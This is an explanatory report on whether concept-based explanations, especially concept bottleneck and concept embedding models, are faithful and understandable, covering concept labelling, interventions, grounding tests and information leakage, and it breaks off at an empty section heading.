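# Whether concept-based explanations of model decisions are faithful and understandable to humans

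## What a concept-based explanation claims

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's decision in terms of properties that people already use. An image classifier turns pixels into a label through thousands of intermediate numbers, none of which means anything to the person relying on the label. A concept-based explanation replaces those numbers with something like "the chest is striped and the throat is not white, so this is probably species A". Researchers have built such explanations for medical scans, text, video and time series, but images still dominate. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on one family of concept-based models and found that over 80% dealt only with images.

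The field has no agreed definition of a concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) instead says that different people should attach similar meanings to a concept, that its examples should look alike, and that its presence should be necessary for predicting the class correctly. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) by default counts any notion that natural language can describe, such as "fluffy ear", but also quotes a definition that admits only features "important for the model's decision-making process". Requiring importance is awkward when checking an explanation, because whether the decision depends on the concept is one of the things to find out. This report uses "concept" to mean a property that a person can name and recognise in an input, whether or not the model uses it.

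A concept score is the number a model gives for how strongly a concept is present in one input. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) treats a concept as a symbol, such as "red", paired with the set of things it applies to, and the score as the probability that an input belongs to that set. On this reading, a score of 0.9 for "striped chest" means the model assigns a probability of 0.9 that the bird has a striped chest.

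### The concept bottleneck model

Most current work descends from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who revived an older idea from face and animal recognition: predict the concepts first, then decide from the concepts alone. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept encoder *g* turns an input *x* into *k* concept scores, and the task predictor *f* turns those scores into the final decision, so that the whole model is

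*ŷ = f(g(x))*.

The task predictor receives only the scores, so anything in the image that affects the decision has to pass through those *k* numbers, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck". An ordinary neural network is easy to turn into a CBM by resizing one layer to *k* units and adding a penalty whenever a unit differs from the label for its concept. The training data is harder to obtain because it needs concept labels as well as answers.

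Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was grading the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays (36,369 observations), with 10 concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was identifying 200 bird species in the 11,788 photographs of the CUB dataset, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The models lost little accuracy by using the bottleneck. On the knees, the best CBMs had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 compared with 0.441, on a severity scale from 0 to 3). On the birds, the CBMs misidentified between 19.9% and 24.3% of the test images, depending on the training method, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

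Suppose a model decides whether a bird belongs to species A using only two concepts and a linear task predictor. The predictor multiplies each concept's score by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant, called the bias.

| | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| White throat | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), converts the total of 1.1 into a probability of about 0.75. The table is the explanation. It shows that the striped chest counted heavily for species A and the hint of a white throat counted slightly against it.

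How the developers train the two parts affects what the scores end up measuring. In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict concept labels from images while *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels, and the two meet only when the model is in use. In *sequential* training, *g* comes first, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* actually produces, errors included. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise

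task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much a wrong concept costs relative to a wrong answer. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no concepts in it, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential version.

Koh and colleagues got their lowest CBM error on the birds with joint training. However, joint training also lets the task influence the concept scores. *g* can lower the total loss by making the "striped chest" score more useful for predicting the species but less accurate about the chest. Knab and colleagues associate joint training with leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the task predictor through the concept representation without being part of the concepts' meaning. Independent training reduces this risk but needs concept labels to train both parts.

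### Correcting a concept

Intervention set CBMs apart from earlier explanation methods. A person replaces a predicted concept score with a corrected one, and the model decides again. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a plain chest in the photograph where the model gave 0.9 for stripes. Setting that score to 0 removes 1.8 from the sum, which falls to −0.7, and the probability of species A drops from about 0.75 to about 0.33. This changes the model's answer, and the birdwatcher can attribute the change to the corrected stripe score.

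The same operation can also test how much the decision depended on a concept. Someone who agrees that the chest is striped may still set the score to 0 to see how the decision changes. Barbiero and colleagues call a correction a ground-truth intervention, and they call setting a fixed value, whether or not it is true, a do-intervention.

Both kinds of intervention change only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can improve the diagnosis, even though causing swelling in the patient would not cause arthritis. Painting the stripes out of the photograph is different because it changes the input, and the concept encoder may or may not register the change. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also counts such edits as interventions, but from here on this report uses the word only for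 changes to the score.

Interventions can improve predictions considerably. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by looking up the true concept values, and correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), edits guided by concept labels raised accuracy on the bird photographs from 76.46% to 83.16%. A control that scrambled the pairing of labels and scores indicated that the gain depended on pairing them correctly. Real people tire, unlike a simulated expert, but they do target their corrections. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that a participant intervened were about five times as high when the model had got the concepts wrong.

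Putting in the true concept values can also make predictions worse, as it did slightly for a joint knee model that Koh and colleagues trained with λ at only 0.01. The model's scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after, so the correct value for "bone spur" was no longer the value the task predictor had learned to use.

### Two relatives: concept embeddings and post-hoc explanations

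A CBM passes only one number per concept to its task predictor, and it loses accuracy when its list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaces each number with a vector. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the concept's score. If "striped chest" scores 0.9, the mixture is 90% "present" and 10% "absent". The task predictor receives the mixed vectors, and an intervention that sets a score to 0 replaces the mixture with the "absent" vector. The user still sees a list of scores, as in a CBM. But the vectors vary from image to image, so two birds with identical scores can receive different decisions, which cannot happen in a CBM.

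A post-hoc explanation starts from an already trained model, usually one built without any concepts in mind. TCAV, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), lets an analyst specify a concept through a set of examples, such as pictures of striped things, and then relates the concept to the model's internal activations. This works on models already in use and needs no concept labels during training. However, nothing in such a model forces its decision to depend on the concept. Koh and colleagues note that even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change that concept alone. In their bird experiment, concepts read out of a standard network were also wrong more often, about 9% of the time, against 3% for the CBMs.

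### Faithfulness, plausibility and comprehension

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by humans. It produces sentences that sound like reasons but may have nothing to do with the model. The plausibility of such a sentence is harmful if a judge weighing a prediction of reoffending mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

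An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a bird classifier relies on the reeds in the background, an explanation that cites the reeds would seem silly to a birdwatcher but would be correct. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that a significant share of its explanations were only partly plausible, because the image classifiers relied on a mix of relevant and spurious concepts. If those explanations are faithful, the reliance on spurious concepts is a fault in the classifiers, and a method tuned to produce plausible explanations would have hidden it.

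Comprehension is separate from both. It means that a person can follow an explanation and draw the right conclusions about the model from it. In Koh and colleagues' knee model, the task predictor was a small neural network with two layers of 50 units between the ten scores and the grade, or about 3,000 weights. A printout of those weights would describe the step from concepts to decision exactly, but no radiologist could use it. The complexity did serve a purpose, since replacing the network with a single linear layer left accuracy before intervention about the same but made corrections less helpful.

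Some authors define these terms differently. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Success at such predictions, usually called simulatability, is useful to measure, but under this definition the knee printout would count as unfaithful because it is hard to read. Barbiero and colleagues explicitly include the reader in their definition of interpretability. They call a function interpretable *to a user* if that user, reasoning independently, reaches the same results. Keeping faithfulness and comprehension separate, as Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) also do in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, is useful in practice because an unfaithful explanation has to be discarded, while an incomprehensible one may only need a simpler underlying model.

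Faithfulness and understandability are both matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions about faithfulness still vary across tasks and models.

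### Three questions to ask of an explanation

A CBM's explanation seems faithful by design, because the model computes its decision from the concepts it displays. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting that argument for any model, because "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. For the bird in the table, three things need to be verified in order, because a failure in an early step undermines the later ones. For example, if the 0.9 has nothing to do with stripes, someone who follows the arithmetic perfectly will still be wrong about the model.

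A concept score should be grounded, meaning that it responds to the evidence a person would use. The score for "striped chest", for example, should respond to stripes on the chest. An ungrounded score can still match its label most of the time, for instance by responding to the head shape of a species that happens to have a striped chest. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that this also undermines interventions, because the task predictor learns to use the score as evidence of the species, while a person who corrects it after inspecting the chest enters a number that describes the chest. When they blurred the body part that a concept referred to, the scores of a CEM fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

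*Does the decision depend only on the concepts?* Even if 0.9 and 0.2 are accurate scores for the chest and the throat, the sum in the table explains the decision only if nothing else affected it. In a CEM, other information can enter through the vectors. When Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species from a CEM's displayed scores alone, their accuracy was 7 to 15 percentage points lower than the model's, depending on the concept labels used in training. A CBM uses only the scores, but they can still carry more information than their names suggest.

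Anyone can follow the step from concepts to decision when it involves only two weights and a bias, because they can redo the sum. Koh and colleagues' full bird model is also linear, but it has 112 concepts and 200 species, which comes to 22,400 weights. Only tests with people can show whether they can follow a model of that size. Knab and colleagues found few user studies of CBMs, and those often tested whether the concept names meant something to participants, not whether participants could use the explanations to make decisions or find faults in the model.

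## Checking that the concepts mean what their names say

A concept encoder learns to recognise a concept such as "striped chest" from labelled examples, so checking a concept score starts with the labels. People can annotate the model's own images, developers can use a separate dataset that illustrates the concept, or a vision-language model, which relates images to text, can label the images automatically. Label errors from any of these sources may not affect the accuracy of the final decision, because the task predictor adapts to whatever the scores measure.

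### Where concept labels come from

Labelling the CUB photographs by hand took almost 3.7 million judgements, because one crowd worker per photograph marked each of 312 attributes as present or absent. Workers make mistakes, so Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and used a majority vote within each species to give all its photographs the same labels. The vote corrects isolated mistakes, but it also assigns a leg colour to birds whose legs are out of sight and erases differences between males and females.

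Using a dataset that already has concept labels avoids annotating the model's own images. Broden, a common choice, is a large collection of pictures with labels for textures, object parts and other concepts. But its striped pictures may look nothing like a bird's striped chest, and a model that learned stripes from fabric may fail to recognize them on feathers.

Vision-language models can supply labels in several ways. CLIP places images and phrases in a common space, so a photograph's closeness to the phrase "striped chest" can serve as a label. Grounding DINO, an object detector, searches an image for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it. LLaVA answers questions about images, so developers can ask it whether the chest is striped.

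Debole, Passerini and colleagues found in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) that the quality of such labels varies widely between datasets. On the birds, Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 (nearly all of its "present" labels were right) and a recall of 0.90 (it found most of the concepts that were there). On celebrity faces, the best model was LLaVA, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects, no model's precision exceeded 0.32.

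The bird figures may make the models look better than they are, because the labelling procedure can put information about the species into the labels even where the photograph shows no sign of the concept. The prompt for LLaVA began with the name of the image's class. *VLG-CBM* (2024), which introduced Grounding DINO labels for CBMs, has the detector look only for concepts that a language model has listed for the image's known class. The lists can also be odd. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" among the published concepts for classifying photographs of birds.

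A model can predict accurately even when its concept labels are poor. When Debole and colleagues trained models to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 facial concepts, the models with automatic labels scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the task, as high as a CBM with human labels. But their concept scores were far worse at separating faces with a concept from faces without it. The area under the ROC curve, which is normally 0.5 for random ranking, was 0.32 to 0.51 for these models, compared with 0.75 for the CBM.

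CLIP dates from 2021 and the LLaVA version was small, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models. Labelling seems to have improved since *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measured an accuracy of 24% for CLIP's concept scores on CUB. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a multimodal language model that labelled one image at a time agreed with CUB's human labels 74% of the time, though the human labels are noisy and some of the disagreements may be due to errors in them. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL labelled common categories well but uncommon or ambiguous ones much worse. Automatic labels therefore most need checking when the concepts are specialist ones, such as those a radiologist uses.

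### A definition for the concept layer

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that add concepts to an already trained network. The network stays fixed and turns an image *x* into activations *a(x)*. A small trainable layer π, the concept projection, turns those activations into concept scores, and a task predictor decides from the scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues call π faithful if it minimises the average of

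*L*(π(*a(x)*), *c*)

over the task distribution, meaning the images the finished model will work on, paired with their true concept values *c*. *L* is a penalty for the distance between score and truth. In the ideal case the score equals the expected value of the concept given the image, so that among images scoring 0.9 for "striped chest", about 90% show a striped chest.

This definition is narrower than the faithfulness of a whole explanation because it leaves out the task predictor. It also ignores where in the image the evidence lies. If the birds with striped chests were exactly the birds with crests, a layer that responded only to the crest would satisfy the definition. But the definition gives a precise way to ask when bad labels lead to a bad concept layer.

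### Why random label errors can average out

Suppose the layer is linear, uses a standard loss and trains until it reaches the minimum. At that point, the average of (score − supplied label) × activation is zero for every activation in the network. If it were not, a small change to the weights would still improve the fit. Now replace the supplied labels with the true ones. Because the first average is zero, all that remains is the average of

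(supplied label − true label) × activation.

If this average is also zero for every activation, the layer also minimizes the loss on the true labels, even though it was never trained on them. This happens when the training labels are correct or when their errors are unrelated to anything the network represents. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that labels "boat" whenever it detects water. Those errors correlate with the activations for water, so the average is not zero and the layer partly learns to detect water.

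Random errors still pull the scores towards the middle. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the average label is 0.75 for a striped chest and 0.25 for a plain one. The dividing line stays at 0.5, and a layer can learn it from enough examples. In the experiment described below, a layer trained with 25% of its labels flipped still classified 98% of concepts correctly.

The argument applies to a linear layer on a fixed network, not to a deep encoder that can memorise individual wrong labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) randomly flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels and found that corrections to standard CBMs became significantly less effective.

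To detect systematic errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlated the label errors with the network's activations. On CUB and a synthetic dataset, errors from CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3, a newer image model, correlated significantly with the activations, but errors from randomly flipping labels did not. Computing the errors requires true labels for at least a sample of images.

### Estimating the harm from a borrowed dataset

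Labels in a borrowed dataset may be perfectly accurate and still teach the layer the wrong thing, because the images differ from those of the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the size of this problem by training a simple classifier to tell the two datasets apart from the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the datasets is

*d* ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. One that is wrong 10% of the time gives 1.6, and one that never errs gives the maximum of 2. A result from the theory of domain adaptation then limits the concept error on the task images:

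task error ≤ error on the borrowed images + *d*/2 + two further terms.

One of the further terms shrinks as the samples grow. The other is small if a single layer could do well on both datasets, which requires the concept to mean the same thing in each.

The estimate needs no concept labels for the task images, and it tracked the actual loss of accuracy closely. The correlation was above 0.9 across pairs of synthetic datasets and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, although comparing only two datasets provides limited evidence. The formula is a weak guarantee, because at the maximum distance it adds 1 to an error that cannot exceed 1. It works better for choosing between candidate datasets, but it can still overstate or understate the harm. It may overstate the harm if the classifier separates the datasets by something irrelevant to the concept, such as the background. It will understate the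 harm when a concept's meaning differs between datasets, because it doesn't detect such differences. Schmalwasser and colleagues, for example, had to match "upperparts" in CUB with "body" in Broden, which are not quite the same thing.

### Replacing the task predictor with an oracle

The most revealing experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The true concepts are known for every image, as is the rule that maps them to one of 36 classes. The researchers trained concept layers on good and bad sources of labels and attached two task predictors to each layer. One learned from the layer's scores in the usual way. The other was an oracle that applied the true rule, so it could not adapt to what the scores measured.

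| How the concept layer learned | Concepts correct on task images | Trained predictor | Oracle predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
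| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect throughout, but its accuracy did not show whether "striped" meant striped. It could learn that a certain mixture of wrong scores usually came from a red square. Even scores from random, meaningless concepts can support accurate decisions this way. With the oracle, accuracy fell to 21% for the layer trained on abstract patterns and to 4% for the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels. Guessing would give about 3%.

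The Grounding DINO row also shows how concept accuracy can be misleading. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a layer can get most of them right by always predicting "absent". Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts that were present, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to its training on natural photographs. The 4% therefore doesn't indicate how well it would do on real birds.

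Their error correlation gave a misleading ranking here. They name Grounding DINO as the preferred labeller because it had the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but it ranked last by a wide margin under the oracle. Correlation measures how systematic the errors are, not how large they are, so it cannot replace a direct test of the scores.

### What the CUB labels can support

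Few real tasks come with a known rule from concepts to classes, and the standard benchmark's concept labels don't always match its photographs. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels that most CBMs train on with the crowd workers' original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Among the roughly 55% of pairs where the worker was certain, agreement was still only about 84%. Some disagreements arose because the concept was hidden in the photograph, some because the vote that set the species label overruled a minority of that species' images, and some because the worker was wrong, for example describing a bird's tail when only its head was visible. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present and the species label marked it as absent.

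This affects how to interpret the high concept accuracies in the literature, such as Koh and colleagues' 3% error on bird concepts, which was measured against species-level labels. In Saralajew and colleagues' runs, a CBM and a CEM both matched those labels about 95% of the time but the per-image labels only about 81% of the time. A model can match every species-level label by recognising the species and looking up its list of concepts, without using the chest or the tail. Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy far above 82% is possible only with such cues to the species. Their argument assumes that the workers' labels describe what is visible. Where the worker was wrong and the species label right, a model that responded to the visible evidence would also beat 82%, so 82% is a rough warning threshold rather than an exact ceiling.

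They also tested how accurately a bird's species can be predicted from the true concepts in its photograph. Classifiers given only the workers' 112 labels named the right species at most 37.5% of the time, whether they were linear models, neural networks or decision trees. The CBM reached 73% and the CEM 77% with species-level labels. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because one worker labelled each photograph, with errors, and a yes-or-no label discards detail that an image model can use, such as how yellow the wing is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a reference band. A model that scores well above it may still have grounded concepts, but its developers need to show where the extra accuracy comes from.

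### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Some of the information behind the CEM's predictions comes from outside the displayed scores, which is why predictions from those scores alone were up to 15 points less accurate than the model's own. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the species from one part of the model. With per-image labels, a probe on the CEM's internal concept vectors was right 68.6% of the time, about as often as the CEM itself (67.5%), so the probes were strong enough to find the information missing from the displayed scores when it was present. The CBM's shortfall was small, about 1 point with per-image labels and 4 with species-level labels, and may only reflect a difference in how the probe and the model's own task predictor were trained.

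The scores can also contain information about the species that has nothing to do with the named concept. To find out how this information gets in, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each score could draw on. A probe on the scores identified the species 72% of the time when the network used the whole image, 43% when each score came from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Most of the species information in the scores therefore came from a wider area than one patch. Small patches also cut off shapes and patterns, and concept accuracy fell from 96% with the whole image to 90% with the larger patches and 76% with the smaller ones. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised the probe's accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

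Working from patches also let Saralajew and colleagues trace each score to the place that produced it. They checked whether the strongest patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part in the concept's name, on images 224 pixels wide. With species-level labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, and because all photographs of a species share these labels, the head is also a good clue to every other concept. Training on per-image labels narrowed the gap to 59% and 46%, but tail and leg concepts stayed below 10%. The test included only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present, so it does not cover false alarms.

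### Covering the part

Most models do not allow such tracing, but anyone can hide the relevant part of an image and check whether the concept score falls. Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's scores by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random place and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated body part. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The blur removed information the decision depended on, but a person reading the concept scores would hardly have noticed.

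Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, found much the same by blacking out parts of images. On CUB, a CBM's scores changed by 0.113 when the mask covered the relevant part and by 0.107 when it covered an irrelevant one; a CEM's changed by 0.035 and 0.034. Masking a bird's tail left the prediction of its tail colour intact, because the model could infer the colour from the head and body. Raman and colleagues prove that when other concepts predict a concept well, an encoder can achieve low error on it using only those concepts. The difference was larger on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. There, the CBM's scores changed by 0.144 for relevant masks and 0.095 for irrelevant ones.

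The test can mislead in several ways. A black patch makes an image unlike anything in training, so a score may move because the image is strange. Masking other parts of the image as a control helps, and Raman and colleagues got similar results when they filled the patch with an average colour. A score very close to 1 may also barely move even when the evidence behind it becomes much weaker. Passing the test does not rule out other influences either. On synthetic images of independent shapes, a CBM's score for a shape changed by 0.50 when the mask covered that shape and by 0.05 when it covered another. But when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes outside the shape, they could move the score across its full range.

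Averages can also hide failures. Saralajew and colleagues' 33-pixel model responded strongly to blurring on average, with a drop of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the drop was 0.755 for the head and only 0.135 for other parts.

### Doing the checks in order

To compare the model's concept scores with per-image labels, the auditor takes a sample of the images the model will be used on and asks at least two people to label what is visible, without telling them the class. The annotators' rate of agreement indicates how much accuracy to expect from the model. This rate can't be measured in CUB, where only one worker labelled each photograph. The auditor should calculate accuracy for each concept, separately for images that have it and images that lack it, so that a model that always scores a concept as absent doesn't pass. The same labels can help repair a weak concept layer. In *Concepts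 Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) spread a small number of expert labels to similar images and got more accurate concepts than from vision-language models alone, even with labels for only 1% of the data.

An auditor can check the model's concept scores with an *oracle predictor*. If the task has a known rule, such as a clinical scoring system, the auditor applies it to the scores. Otherwise, a task predictor trained only on true concept labels, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, can stand in for the oracle. The auditor then compares the predictor's accuracy on the true concepts with its accuracy on the model's scores. On CUB, the predictor would reach only about 37% accuracy even with the workers' own labels, so low accuracy on the model's scores would not by itself be evidence against the concept layer.

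The last test is to cover the relevant part of the bird. Only concepts with correct scores need it, because a correct score for the chest may still depend on the head. The auditor covers the named part, an unrelated part and a random area of the same size, and compares how much the score drops in each case, separately for each concept. Overall size and shape have no single part to cover, so it is more useful to test them with photographs that break the usual pattern, such as an unusually small bird of a large species.

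## Checking that the decision depends only on the concepts

A concept score can respond to the right evidence and still carry information that its name does not suggest. Suppose a model has to tell bird species A from species B, and both have striped chests that are visible in every photograph. The true value of "striped chest" is 1 for every bird, so it cannot separate the species. But the concept encoder gives 0.87 to birds of species A and 0.83 to birds of species B, perhaps because it also reacts slightly to the beak. A task predictor with a weight of 100 and a bias of −85 turns these scores into 2 and −2, so it can tell the species apart by the sign.

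| | Score | Total | Probability of species A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird of species A | 0.87 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Bird of species B | 0.83 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Either bird, after a person confirms the stripes | 1 | 15 | above 0.99 |

The model identifies every bird correctly, and anyone who reads the scores will agree that both birds have striped chests. But the model decides the species from the second decimal place of the score. This is leakage, because the difference between the two scores has nothing to do with stripes. The last row shows how leakage can spoil an intervention. When a birdwatcher correctly confirms the stripes, the difference between 0.87 and 0.83 disappears, and the model then assigns every bird to species A.

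### Why soft scores carry extra information

Koh and colleagues wrote that a CBM's prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". This is true, but the bottleneck limits only how many numbers reach the task predictor, not how much information each one holds. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt traced concept scores back to the pixels that influenced them and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. They suspected that joint training was the cause and suggested training the encoder without reference to the task.

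Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this remedy is not enough. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and a predictor using their true values could only guess. They trained the encoder first, on the concepts alone, and then trained a task predictor on its scores, which was right 69% of the time.

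A soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may lie closer to that boundary than a 0, so the score sorts the other digits by their resemblance to a 4. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Even when every concept score is rounded to 0 or 1, the scores can still carry information unrelated to the concepts' meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues also created meaningless concepts, each by randomly dividing the space of images in two. With 100 of these concepts, yes-or-no labels predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy. Soft scores for the same concepts reached 92%, and a network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%.

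Leakage gets worse when the concept list lacks something the task needs. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. The answer depends on the third number whenever those two concepts disagree, so the true concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained concept bottleneck models exceeded 90% because each of their two concept scores also carried information about the missing number, predicting its sign with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75.

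In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute this to the training objective. A CBM learns to predict each concept from its part of the representation, so that part must hold information about the concept, but nothing in the objective stops it from holding other information too. Their minimal CBM also learns to predict that part of the representation from the concept's label. In the example above, both species have the label 1, so the best single prediction of the score would be 0.85. Each score's difference of 0.02 from that prediction would count as an error, and training would push the model to remove it.

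### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written I(*a*; *b*), which is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what a predicted score *ĉ* reveals about the answer *y* with what the true concept *c* reveals:

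CTL = max(0, [I(*ĉ*; *y*) − I(*c*; *y*)] / H(*y*)),

where H(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. With equal numbers of species A and species B, H(*y*) is 1 bit. The score in the example settles the species, so I(*ĉ*; *y*) is also 1 bit. The true concept never varies, so I(*c*; *y*) is 0. The CTL is therefore 1, the highest possible value.

A second measure, the interconcept leakage score (ICL), makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. It is above zero if, for example, the scores for "striped chest" and "white throat" predict each other better than the actual features do. A model's overall CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts.

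Accuracy alone can miss large differences in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on a version of Shapes3D, the set of computer-drawn objects. The models differed only in λ, the weight on concept errors, which was 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Both predicted every concept and answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model did as well as a task predictor trained on true concepts from the start, but the second did 67 percentage points worse. Across six versions of three synthetic datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and the CTL ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

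The scores also helped identify what makes leakage worse. Leakage was higher with a low λ and with representations that had more room than a yes-or-no concept needs. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Using a linear task predictor when the true rule was not linear increased it in seven of nine, because the model distorted the concept scores to compensate. A simple task predictor is therefore easier to read but can make the concept scores less accurate. Raising λ reduced leakage without eliminating it, and very high values made the models worse at the task.

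A CTL above zero can reflect legitimate information. Suppose species B scores 0.83 because its stripes are fainter. Most people would say that faintness belongs to the concept, but the label is only yes or no, so the CTL counts the difference as leakage. The CTL can also be too low, because an inaccurate score loses some legitimate information about the answer, and this loss can cancel out leaked information in the subtraction. And because the CTL is computed for one concept at a time, it can miss information that emerges only when the task predictor combines several scores.

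A very low score may even be a warning that the model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* computed both scores for four kinds of model. The CTL was 0.052 for a CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant that also uses vectors. It was only 0.002 for an energy-based model, because that model predicted the answer from the image without using its concept scores.

CEMs are hard to measure this way because their task predictor receives long vectors. Estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of dimensions grows, so subtracting the value for a yes-or-no concept from the value for a vector gives a misleading result. Parisini and colleagues compared CEMs with one another instead. They argue that nothing in a CEM's training restricts what its vectors contain, as long as they predict the concept, and they found that stronger concept supervision typically increased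 interconcept leakage. In their 2025 preprint, they concluded that CEMs "are not interpretable". In the version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they present CEMs as a case study and describe the leakage between concepts and task as "present by design". This is consistent with the audit of CUB models by Saralajew and colleagues, who found species information in a CEM's vectors that was missing from its displayed scores.

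*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test that needs no estimate of mutual information. The test retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels are unrelated to the image or the answer. A model that decided only from its concepts would then do no better than chance, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The Label-free CBM, a widely used design that takes its concept labels from CLIP, leaked strongly in these tests, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. Because the test retrains the model, it measures how much leakage a design permits, which may be more than the original model uses.

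### When two linear layers become one

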